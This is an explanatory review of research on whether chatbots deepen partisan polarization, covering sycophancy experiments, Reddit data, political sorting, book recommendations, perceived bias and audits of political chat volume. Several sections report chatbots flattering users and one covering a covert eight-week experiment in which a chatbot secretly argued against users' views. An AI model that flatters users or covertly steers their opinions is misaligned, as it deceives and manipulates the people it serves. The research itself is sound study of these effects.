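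The effects of sycophancy look larger in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than those with a less agreeable one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. Telling people that the advice came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference.

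Iyer reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's perspective. If Carol complains about Republicans, a chatbot might likewise leave out their perspective and make her more convinced that they are to blame. But people in a dispute with a friend know only their own side in detail and may have no firm opinion about who was wrong. Most partisans made up their minds about the other party long ago, so a chatbot may change their views less.

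### More ideological but less hostile on Reddit

Evidence from ordinary online discussion complicates the idea that more extreme opinions bring more hostility. In Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, the data are 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers compared how comments changed after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with how they had changed after the same date a year earlier:

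effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

Wang and colleagues scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on which phrases Democrats and Republicans used in Congress. After the release, liberal-leaning authors' comments moved 0.003 points further left, and conservative-leaning authors' comments moved the same distance further right. The researchers call this shift substantial because it would take a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Such a small shift can do that only because so many comments score very close to zero.

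Comments also became less hostile. An automated measure scored their toxicity (insults, threats and obscenity) from 0 to 1, and the score fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173. The shift toward the extremes was concentrated among people who seldom commented, and their writing began to look more like a chatbot's. Toxicity fell mainly among frequent commenters, whose writing showed much less sign of AI help. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more civil.

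A study of Reddit comments attributes the shift toward the extremes to sycophancy. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved toward the position of the post they answered. A liberal's reply came out more liberal when it answered another liberal and more moderate when it answered a conservative. Because people on Reddit mostly talk with their own side, the overall effect was to push liberal and conservative comments further apart.

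The study can't establish that ChatGPT caused any of this. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no similar shift. This helps to rule out the midterm elections on November 8 as the cause, but not events after ChatGPT's release, such as the criminal referral of Donald Trump on December 19, which the researchers mention as a possible influence.

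The researchers also don't know who used ChatGPT. They estimated it from features of the text, such as how predictable the wording was. For some analyses, they counted the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted, regardless of how many really were, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The average comment had only 34 words, which gives a detector little text to analyze.

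Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people posted, not what they believed, so even if ChatGPT changed the comments, it may not have changed how the commenters felt about the issues or their party. A Democrat who asks a chatbot to polish a reply may post something more liberal than she would have written, without feeling any differently about either. The researchers also use "affective polarization" to mean hostile language, but someone can write politely about a party and still rate it 5 out of 100 on a feeling thermometer.

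### From certainty to party

If a chatbot made Carol's opinion on guns 2.68 points more extreme, and guns were the only issue that mattered to her, she would become about 0.8 points warmer toward the Democrats. This uses the earlier rate of 0.3 points of party feeling for each point of opinion. If guns were one of ten equally important issues, she would become about 0.08 points warmer. Even these estimates assume that the chatbot is instructed to validate her and that the effect lasts.

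Nobody seems to have measured how much certainty about an issue affects people's feelings about a party, so that effect is harder to estimate. Carsey and Layman found that people's opinions on an issue can change their party when they care about the issue and know where the parties stand. Carol could become more certain about a gun law without caring more about it.

A bigger problem is that agreeing with someone's opinion is different from praising their party. If a chatbot tells Carol that the evidence supports stricter gun laws, it hasn't said that Democrats are honest or that she belongs among them. She may make that connection herself, since she knows which party favors those laws, or she may just conclude that she is well informed. Rathje and colleagues' participants had a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy after using validating chatbots, but that doesn't obviously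 improve their opinion of any group.

The like-minded discussion groups in England strengthened some people's party identity, but their members were fellow supporters, which a chatbot is not. In the closest chatbot test, by Kim and colleagues, people felt slightly warmer toward their own party when a bot that said it spoke for that party agreed with them than when it disagreed. Ordinary chatbots usually don't claim to speak for a party, so I expect their agreement to have less effect. In Walter's experiment on Ukraine, a chatbot that claimed no party and validated people's opinions left them no colder toward their opponents than one that argued with them.

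The distinction doesn't hold when the opinion is about a party. If Carol writes that Republicans are wrecking the country and the chatbot agrees, it is disparaging the out-party, and she doesn't need to reason from policy to party. This seems the most plausible way for sycophancy to affect partisan feeling, but the two audits mainly tested policy, facts, candidates and the administration's record. Neither reports how often chatbots agree with users' insults about the other party's voters.

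Sycophancy could also strengthen partisan identity by encouraging people to act on their views. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT did this, at least implicitly, in 66% to 99% of conversations with simulated users, depending on the character and tone. It did so most often with the most extreme characters. In Connecticut, a letter that got people to register with a party also made them more likely to identify with it. If a chatbot persuaded Carol to volunteer for a Democratic campaign, her attachment to the party might grow even if her opinions stayed the same. But because the users in the ChatGPT study were simulated, we don't know how often real people would follow such advice.

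None of these researchers measured the strength of people's partisan identity after a sycophantic conversation. Rathje and colleagues measured opinions, certainty and self-image. The Princeton researchers asked participants how they felt about each party, but only before the questions went to ChatGPT. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed people for three weeks but studied their closest relationships, not their politics. Kim and colleagues came closest by measuring warmth toward both parties.

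## Can chatbots tie party more closely to the rest of people's lives?

Chatbots could tie party more closely to people's tastes, habits and group loyalties without changing anyone's opinion on policy. A chatbot might exaggerate how much the two parties' supporters differ, or fit everyday advice to a user's inferred politics. The choice of chatbot could also become a sign of party if Democrats and Republicans come to use different ones. Most of the evidence is about what chatbots produce, and much less of it shows whether people live differently as a result.

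If Denise became a Republican to match her choir and neighbors, social sorting would rise because her party would line up with her religion, county and friends, but issue sorting would fall. Social sorting would also rise if she stayed a Democrat, left the choir and moved to a city.

### Why overlapping identities matter

Sonia Roccas and Marilynn Brewer, psychologists whose work Mason summarizes, studied people who belong to several groups. When those groups overlap so much that they feel like one, people tend to be less tolerant of outsiders and feel more negative about them. When the groups cut across one another, people are usually more tolerant, partly because outsiders seem less different to them and partly because they feel they belong among a wider range of people. A Republican is probably an outsider in several ways to Carol, who lives in a big city and never goes to church, while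 Denise may sing next to one in her church choir.

Political scientists have studied a similar idea, called cross-pressures, since the 1940s. The Hoover Institution's *Do Partisans Hate Each Other More Than Ever?*, a review of Mason's book on sorting, gives the classic example. If all Catholics were working-class and from one ethnic group, and all Protestants were from a different class and ethnic group, politics would be less stable than if religion, class and ethnicity were unrelated. Mason says that scholars have found the early studies hard to replicate, but that newer work suggests cross-pressures weaken party attachment and activism.

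Surveys over time can't easily show whether overlapping identities make people angrier about politics, because so much else changed while the parties sorted. For *A Cross-Cutting Calm*, Mason (2016) ran an experiment with 1,100 American adults. She first asked how strongly they identified as Democrats or Republicans, liberals or conservatives, Black, evangelical, secular, or part of the Tea Party, a conservative movement of the time. On this measure, a fully sorted Democrat was liberal, secular and Black, and a fully sorted Republican was conservative, evangelical and a Tea Party supporter.

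Participants then read one of four invented blog posts. One predicted that the reader's own party would easily win the 2012 election, and another predicted that the opposing party would. The other two named no party and predicted success for the policies that one side or the other favors. Highly sorted people reacted more strongly than weakly sorted people to all four posts, with more anger at bad news and more enthusiasm about good news. Strong partisanship and extreme opinions had less consistent effects. For example, strong partisans were more enthusiastic than weak partisans about good news but no angrier about bad news.

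Most of the difference was among the least sorted people. Those with no matching identities were much less angry at bad news than even the weakest partisans or the people with the most moderate opinions. Highly sorted people reacted about as strongly as strong partisans and people with extreme opinions. Cross-cutting identities may therefore calm people more than additional matching ones stir them up.

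Reviewers at the Polarization Research Lab point out several weaknesses. Mason had a fifth group that read nothing, but she did not ask it about emotions, so we can't tell whether bad news raised anger or good news lowered it. She did not fully separate the effect of sorting from those of party identity and ideology, and 1,100 people is a small sample for comparing how different kinds of people react to four messages. She also could not assign religion or race at random, so something else about people with mixed identities, such as less interest in politics, might explain their calm.

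Social sorting may have contributed little to the growth of hostility between the parties. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* found, using data from 1952 to 2020, that Americans' demographic characteristics had hardly become better aligned with party. This alignment could explain at most 2.5% of the rise in affective polarization since 1980, while sorting by attitudes could explain 53% to 63%.

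Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The study counts calling oneself a liberal or a conservative as an attitude, along with feelings about social groups, but Mason treats ideological labels as identities. The 53% to 63% therefore includes some of what she means by sorting. Demographic sorting could also make individuals more hostile, as her experiment suggests, but if that sorting was about as strong in 1980 as it is now, it doesn't explain why hostility grew.

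A chatbot can't change anyone's race or age, so it is least likely to affect demographic sorting. It has a better chance of changing habits, feelings about groups, and the labels people give themselves. If Mason's results apply here, one more Democratic habit would make little difference to Carol, who is already highly sorted. Losing a cross-cutting tie, such as Denise's choir, might matter more.

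### Exaggerated pictures of Democrats and Republicans

People tend to think of a party as a collection of long-standing social groups, such as union members or evangelicals. *The Parties in Our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2018) compared Americans' estimates of such groups' share of each party with the real figures. On average, people thought that 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when 6% were, and that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when 2% did. According to Good Authority's *Democrats are gay, Republicans are rich*, people also overestimated how many Democrats are Black, atheist or in a union, and how many Republicans are evangelicals, Southerners or seniors.

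Ahler and Sood concluded that these mistaken beliefs were genuine and specific to the parties, after testing whether some of the error came from general difficulty with percentages or from respondents using the survey to insult the other side. Most people held the mistaken beliefs, but they were further off about the opposing party than about their own.

People, then, think the parties are much more socially sorted than they are. Such beliefs might partly come true. In *Partisan Hearts and Minds*, Green, Palmquist and Schickler argued that people choose a party by asking which groups they associate with each one and which of those groups best describes them. If Denise thinks that almost no Democrats are evangelicals, she may feel out of place in her party, and a chatbot that repeated the stereotype could add to that feeling. Whether this would ever make someone leave a party is conjecture.

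Lira Luttges and colleagues tested how accurately their bots spoke for a typical Democrat or a typical Republican. They gave the bots six statements about buying environmentally friendly products that 500 partisans had answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged the possible answers, weighting each by the probability that the model would give it. The table compares the bots' scores with the partisans' real views and with what each party guessed about the other. The last two rows pair each party's guess about the other with the guessing party's own true score.

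| | Republicans' score | Democrats' score | Distance between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 | 0.4 |
| Bots that spoke for each party | 3.08 | 4.58 | 1.5 |
| Democrats' picture | 2.16 | 4.15 | 2.0 |
| Republicans' picture | 3.73 | 3.96 | 0.2 |

The bots placed the parties about three and a half times as far apart as they really were. Democrats exaggerated the distance even more, while Republicans slightly underestimated it.

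People's guesses still became more accurate after they had talked with these bots, because a source that is wrong can help someone who is further from the truth. Suppose a person moves part of the way from her old guess to the bot's position:

new guess = old guess + share × (bot's position − old guess)

A Democrat who starts at 2.16 and moves halfway toward the bot's 3.08 ends at 2.62, which reduces her error from about 1.6 points to 1.1. If she kept talking with the bot until she fully shared its view, she would still be about 0.6 points too low, because the bot's own figure is too low by that amount.

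The Republicans' improvement is more puzzling. Their average guess about Democrats, 3.96, was closer to the true score of 4.15 than their bot's 4.58 was. However, an average can be accurate when individual guesses are not, because high and low guesses cancel out. The typical Republican's guess was off by about 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the bot. Suppose one Republican guesses 3.2 and another 4.8. Their average, 4.0, is nearly right, but they are off by 0.95 and 0.65. If both move halfway toward the bot's score, they end at 3.89 and 4.69, which are both closer to the truth. An exaggerating bot misleads those who already know the other party well. A Republican who had guessed exactly 4.15 and moved halfway toward the bot's score would end up 0.2 points too high.

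The bots may also have exaggerated less in conversation than on the questionnaire. When Lira Luttges and colleagues had a language model code the messages, about 46% contradicted a stereotype of the party and only 1.5% confirmed one. In one exchange, a Democrat called traditional values closed-minded, and the Republican bot answered that people in the party understood those values in many ways.

This test measured attitudes toward green products, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would also overstate how many Republicans are rich or how many Democrats are atheists. The participants were also trying to learn what the other party thinks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a joke or a short story about a Republican might get a cruder picture, though this is a guess.

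To weaken sorting, a chatbot could answer questions about a party's supporters with survey figures, including the share who don't fit the stereotype. Lira Luttges and colleagues expect that bots calibrated to survey data would correct people's beliefs better than their own bots did. Some researchers have proposed chatbots that deliberately contradict stereotypes, but these could mislead people in the opposite direction.

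Real partisans are often untypical, which further limits bots that speak for a "typical" member. The same researchers also paired some Democrats and Republicans for short text chats. In one, a Republican said that immigration was good for the country and that such views kept them from fully identifying as a Republican. The Democrat felt much the same about their own party. A bot told to represent a typical Republican would tend to leave out people like this.

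### Restaurants and books

Habits can become linked to party when friends imitate each other. If most of Carol's friends are Democrats, a habit that starts by chance among a few of them can spread to the rest and never reach Republicans. Mason lists social networks and habit among the influences that can strengthen partisanship without making opinions more extreme. A chatbot that recommended the same things to everyone it classified as a Democrat might have a similar effect on people who had never met.

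To test this, Bisbee and colleagues also had the simulated users in their audit ask ChatGPT and Grok for restaurants and books. They matched each restaurant to its listing on Yelp, a review site, and sorted the restaurants by type of food. If politics made no difference, each of the five political characters should have received about 20% of the suggestions in any category.

Politics made little difference for most kinds of food, with American restaurants, bars and Italian places spread almost evenly across the characters. The clearest exception was health food. ChatGPT made 39% of its suggestions in that category to the far-left character. Bisbee and colleagues describe this as about three times the rate for any other character, but it is closer to twice, since the centrist got 20%. Grok suggested cuisines the researchers class as "ethnic" more often to the centrist (27% of such suggestions)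 and the mainstream liberal (25%) than to either conservative (14% each).

These differences would be hard to notice. Health food made up at most about 1% of ChatGPT's suggestions, even to the far-left character. If Carol asked for 50 restaurants a year, at that rate she could expect to hear of one health food place every two years. ChatGPT also recommended more expensive restaurants to conservatives, but by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point price scale.

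The books differed much more. Bisbee and colleagues classified 61 frequently recommended authors, who accounted for about half of all recommendations, as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The table shows how each chatbot divided its recommendations of left-leaning and right-leaning authors among the characters. Each column adds up to about 100%.

| Character | ChatGPT, left-leaning authors | ChatGPT, right-leaning authors | Grok, left-leaning authors | Grok, right-leaning authors |
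|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 29% | 2% | 65% | 1% |
| Mainstream liberal | 22% | 12% | 19% | 5% |
| Centrist | 20% | 10% | 15% | 9% |
| Mainstream conservative | 15% | 23% | 1% | 41% |
| Far right | 14% | 53% | 1% | 44% |

Grok separated its readers by politics almost completely. It recommended the economist Thomas Piketty only to the far-left character, who also received 98% of its recommendations of the writer Naomi Klein. ChatGPT separated readers less and recommended Michelle Obama about equally to everyone. It seldom suggested right-leaning authors, so the 53% in the table is a share of a small number of recommendations. Both chatbots gave more than 60% of their George Orwell recommendations to the far-right character, although the researchers class Orwell as a centrist.

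Bisbee and colleagues present books as a nonpolitical subject and suggest that the chatbots picked up cultural stereotypes from their training data. That is plausible for restaurants, but there is a simpler explanation for books. The simulated users had just been arguing about vaccines, and several writers on the list, including Paul Offit, Seth Mnookin and Robert Sears, are known for writing about them. The chatbots may often have suggested further reading on the argument instead of guessing what a liberal or a conservative reads for pleasure.

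No real person followed the advice in this audit, so any effect on social sorting is conjecture. For the advice to tie Carol more closely to the Democrats, she would have to follow it often enough to change her habits, and either see the new habits as Democratic or meet more Democrats because of them. Having lunch at a vegan café just because she likes the food would not meet these conditions.

Advice could equally weaken sorting if the chatbot relied on what users say they enjoy and ignored their politics. A chatbot told only that Denise likes to sing would recommend choirs, which in her county are full of Republicans. If it had inferred that she was a Democrat and suggested something it associated with Democrats, it might have steered her away from those choirs. A chatbot could also recommend the same Orwell novel to readers on the left and the right.

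### Chatbots as party labels

A product can become a sign of party when one side adopts it and the other avoids it. Some companies and politicians already talk about chatbots in partisan terms. The New Republic reported that when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the model's political tilt as "comparable to Grok." Three months later, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Fox News quoted an official at a conservative media group who accused chatbots of relying on left-wing sources but praised Grok for at least showing where its answers come from.

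Some chatbots take a political side. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. The Political Compass Test has 62 questions on economic and social issues. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 and sorts people into types from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative." The researchers asked each question in three separate chats and used the most common answer.

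Among the mainstream chatbots, ChatGPT and Llama still gave left-leaning answers, while Gemini and the newest Claude model mostly refused to answer. Grok scored further right on the Political Compass than in earlier tests, but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Of the two chatbots from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya came out as a "faith and flag conservative," the position furthest to the right. The other, Truth Search from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited mostly conservative outlets but scored on the left, probably because it runs on the general-purpose search engine Perplexity.

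Respondents to Pew's quiz also rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer, but Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. That 50-point gap is about the average among the human partisans in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Quizzes are a crude measure, as Brookings acknowledges. They reveal little about long conversations, and Arya's answers changed between attempts on 42.5% of the questions. We also can't infer users' politics from a chatbot's. Someone could choose Grok because it comes with X, or use ChatGPT at work because an employer pays for it. To show that the choice of chatbot is linked to party, researchers would have to survey people about both, and ideally repeat the survey later to see whether the link is getting stronger.

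Opinions about a chatbot's slant are a poor substitute for such a survey. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in how language models discuss contentious topics, but a Republican who thinks ChatGPT leans left may still use it for recipes and spreadsheets.

People who object to a chatbot's politics can also boycott it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) mentions "QuitGPT," a campaign among left-wing organizers responding to political donations by AI companies and their executives. The campaign's existence doesn't show how many people quit ChatGPT, or whether they moved to a chatbot that Republicans avoid. If conservatives call ChatGPT woke while people on the left boycott it, using it might not become a sign of either party.

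DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested what happens when people come to believe that a chatbot favors the other party. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

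Before the conversation, a randomly chosen quarter of them read nothing. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased, but not in which direction. A third group learned that the chatbot's training data leaned toward the opposing party. A fourth learned this too, and also read about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans in this group read that Altman had donated to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. All of this was true and the photographs were genuine, so the same company can be made to look like an ally of either party without false information.

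| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| AI may be biased | About the same | No detectable loss |
| Training data favors the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. It also reduced the share of people who completely gave up the mistaken belief from 34% to 22%. The two party warnings had similar effects, so the details about Altman added little. Strong partisans did not react more than weak ones.

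People who had read the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more, which fits the idea that the warning made them want to defend their own side. But DiGiuseppe and Robison asked how people felt about the other party only before the warning, so we can't tell whether the warning changed those feelings. Participants also became somewhat less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations) and trusted chatbots slightly less (by 0.10). The researchers did not ask whether participants would switch to a different chatbot.

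This result differs from the experiments in which people grew warmer toward the other party after talking with a bot that openly spoke for it. Those participants had set out to learn what the other side thinks, whereas in the experiment with warnings, a supposedly neutral source turned out to have a side and then tried to change people's minds. People may resent a source that hides its side more than one that is open about it, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

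The experiment also had no group that learned ChatGPT favored their own party, so it couldn't test whether people would trust such a chatbot more or feel closer to their party by using it. If they did, party-labeled chatbots would have less influence on opponents and more on supporters. Frank might use a Republican chatbot for everything from news to travel plans, which would give him one fewer habit in common with Democrats. This example is entirely hypothetical, and the change would be small for someone with many other Republican habits.

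A chatbot that both parties use and trust is itself a modest cross-cutting tie, a bit like a local football team. According to Harrison, users can prompt many models to take a more neutral stance, which more people trust. Most of the chatbots Brookings tested already avoided rating one party above the other. Companies can also warn users about AI mistakes without much reducing a chatbot's influence, since the general warning about bias had no detectable effect on persuasion.

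## What happens over weeks of ordinary use?

Weeks of ordinary use probably change people's attachment to a party very little, but nobody seems to have measured it. In the best experiment so far, a chatbot inserted political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks and hardly changed people's opinions, but the researchers did not ask how participants felt about the parties. Most people seldom discuss politics with chatbots, which limits any effect that depends on it. People grow closer to chatbots they use regularly, but no study described here connects that closeness with party identity.

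### Eight weeks of quiet argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform with web search, voice mode and most of ChatGPT's other features. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot brought over a summary of their preferences to personalize the new one. For four weeks, participants used it to plan trips, check political claims and look up economic data. Their trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

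In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot. Another 1,422 used one with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The remaining 632 used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

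Suppose a participant named Denise supports a basic income. If she asks the chatbot that has the hidden instruction whether AI will replace bookkeepers, it may mention basic income as one idea people have proposed and add a sentence or two against it. It does this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fits. If she asks for vocal warm-ups for her choir, it gives her only the warm-ups.

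Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about jobs and money. The table shows how far each treatment moved people toward the chatbot's position.

| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
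| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point* | 21 percentage points |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effect of the quiet arguments plausibly lies between zero and 0.069 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

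The comparison is somewhat unfair to the quiet arguments, though. Participants answered the questions minutes after the open conversation, while some of them had last seen a quiet argument weeks earlier. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the effect faded over a similar period. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly either praised social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, which could be chance. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.06 in nine weeks.

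Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have shown how long both effects lasted. They canceled it because the first effect was so small.

The researchers also recorded participants' party and ideology, but used them only to describe the participants and check that the groups were similar. Neither the main results nor the appendices report party identification, warmth toward the parties or partisan identity as an outcome. The other outcomes were trust in the platform, opinions of it, attitudes toward AI and the number of messages people sent.

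### Why did so little get through?

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, so many participants never encountered the argument. After five weeks, a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then put a daily economics story and some suggested conversation topics on everyone's home page, and by the end the share had risen to 60%.

Not every mention was a clear argument for the assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an estimate of the effect on those it reached:

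effect among people reached = average effect ÷ share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The published estimate, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.068. Even the people who encountered an argument moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, so the rarity of the arguments explains only part of the result. The quiet remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in the conversations where it came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

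Repeated attempts didn't make the chatbot more persuasive either. The researchers used people's conversations in the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third predicted to give the most openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but the first group was no more persuaded.

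Fading probably explains some of the rest. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the effect of being in the quiet-argument group was 0.099 standard deviations. Among those with an opening in the last week, it was 0.059. This analysis was unplanned, and people who discuss the economy the day before a survey may be unusual in other ways. But the difference is what we would expect if a remark changes someone's mind slightly and the effect then wears off.

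People who saw the quiet arguments were also more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to say that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12), and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 each). These differences are small, and people who saw the arguments trusted the platform as much as others did and sent about as many messages. But participants were paid for their conversations, so a commercial chatbot might lose users more easily.

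All this makes it less plausible that a company could change millions of people's opinions on an issue by adding a secret instruction to its chatbot. To have a larger effect, the chatbot would have to raise the issue more often or argue harder, which users would notice more easily. Outsiders could also detect the change by sending the chatbot the same questions every week and comparing its answers.

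The experiment doesn't show that stronger methods would fail. Velez and colleagues used only a written instruction, whereas a company could train its model to persuade or have it rely on biased sources. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and those who did knew they might see persuasive material. But payment and the added home-page features gave the chatbot more opportunities than it would normally have, and the researchers expect even smaller effects on an issue that divides the parties.

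### Does the result carry over to partisan identity?

The result applies fairly well to spillover from opinions to party feeling. Suppose basic income were the only issue Denise cared about. At the earlier rate of 0.3, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in her opinion would change her feeling about the Democrats by about 0.01 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point on a thermometer where ratings have a standard deviation of 25. If she doesn't associate basic income with either party, there is no reason to expect even that much. In the seven-week experiment with X's feed, opinions changed more than three times as much, and the measure of partisanship didn't change.

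It carries over much less well to changes that don't begin with an opinion. Kim and colleagues found that their partisan chatbots changed feelings but hardly any opinions, and concluded that "reducing polarization need not require persuasion." The same should be true of increasing it. So we can't tell from a small effect on opinions about basic income whether participants came to like Republicans less.

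The chatbot with the hidden instruction also argued against its users, whereas a chatbot that strengthened partisan identity would more likely agree with them. Agreement may be harder to notice. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues saw chatbots that validated their views as unbiased, so the small penalty that Velez and colleagues found for chatbots that disagreed with users might not apply to chatbots that flatter them.

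Chatbots may have more occasions to talk about parties than to argue about policy. Suppose Carol asks how to get through Thanksgiving with a brother-in-law who votes Republican. A chatbot could tell her that he is probably worried about the same things she is, or that people like him are impossible to reason with. No policy comes up, and someone sorting conversations by main topic would file this one under family. Similar occasions arise when users ask for a joke about Democrats, a summary of the morning's news, or a toast for an uncle running for the county board.

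Still, even many chatbot conversations seem unlikely to change someone's party attachment directly if party never comes up. In one of the studies by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats who argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs felt about as warmly toward Republicans as those who played Space Invaders did. Most everyday conversations, about spreadsheets or dinner or a rash, have just as little to do with party.

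### How often do people talk politics with chatbots?

The best published figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they depend heavily on what counts as political. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, uses Anthropic's public data for April and May.

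| When (2026) | What counts | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics as the main topic | About 0.5% |
| Late September | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touches on politics | About 10% |
| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

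In the spring, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Political conversations became about 20% more common in states that held their primaries in May. That increase and the Election Day figures suggest that people turn to chatbots when a vote is near. Huddy and Bankert say campaigns also bring out the expressive side of partisanship at these times. A yearly average may therefore understate how much political talk happens when it could matter most.

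People mostly want information. Only 3% of the political conversations in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help with a decision in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Many of these carry no party label, so help with them may have little to do with party.

To see what these shares could mean for one person, suppose someone has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, and is exactly average. At the September rates:

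conversations touching on politics = 520 × 0.0575 ≈ 30

conversations about elections or voting = 520 × 0.0051 ≈ 3

These figures are shares of conversations rather than of people, so a few users like Carol, who talks politics most evenings, could account for many of the political conversations. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's. On the platform that Velez and colleagues ran, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms, close to Anthropic's September figure for elections. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

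Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that scarce attention will limit what persuasive AI can do. He considers persuading someone the "easy" part, and thinks it is harder to get their attention or change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate from Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign spends $48 to $75 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

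Other persuasion researchers largely agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that political content varies far more in how often people see it than in how persuasive it is, so reaching people often may matter more than arguing well. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose chatbots collected petition signatures, suspect that exposure is also the main limit on changing behavior.

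Everyday use of a chatbot solves part of this problem, because Carol opens it herself and it doesn't need to interrupt her television program. It still has to get her attention onto politics, and the quiet arguments about basic income suggest that this is hard to do without being noticed. It should be hardest with people like Denise, who follow politics without much feeling. It is hardly a problem with people who bring up politics themselves, but Velez and colleagues note that these are probably the most politically engaged users, whose attitudes are the hardest to change. They may still be the easiest to move to action, since the petition experiments raised signing mostly among people who already agreed.

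### Trust, memory and companionship

A person who uses the same chatbot for months might come to treat it like a friend, and friends influence how people feel about parties. For a chatbot to have the same influence, users would have to grow close to it and, because of that, give more weight to its remarks about the parties. There is decent evidence that users grow closer to chatbots, but almost none that closeness has this effect.

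Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, another group's received summaries of them, and a third group's received a profile based on a long survey the person filled in beforehand.

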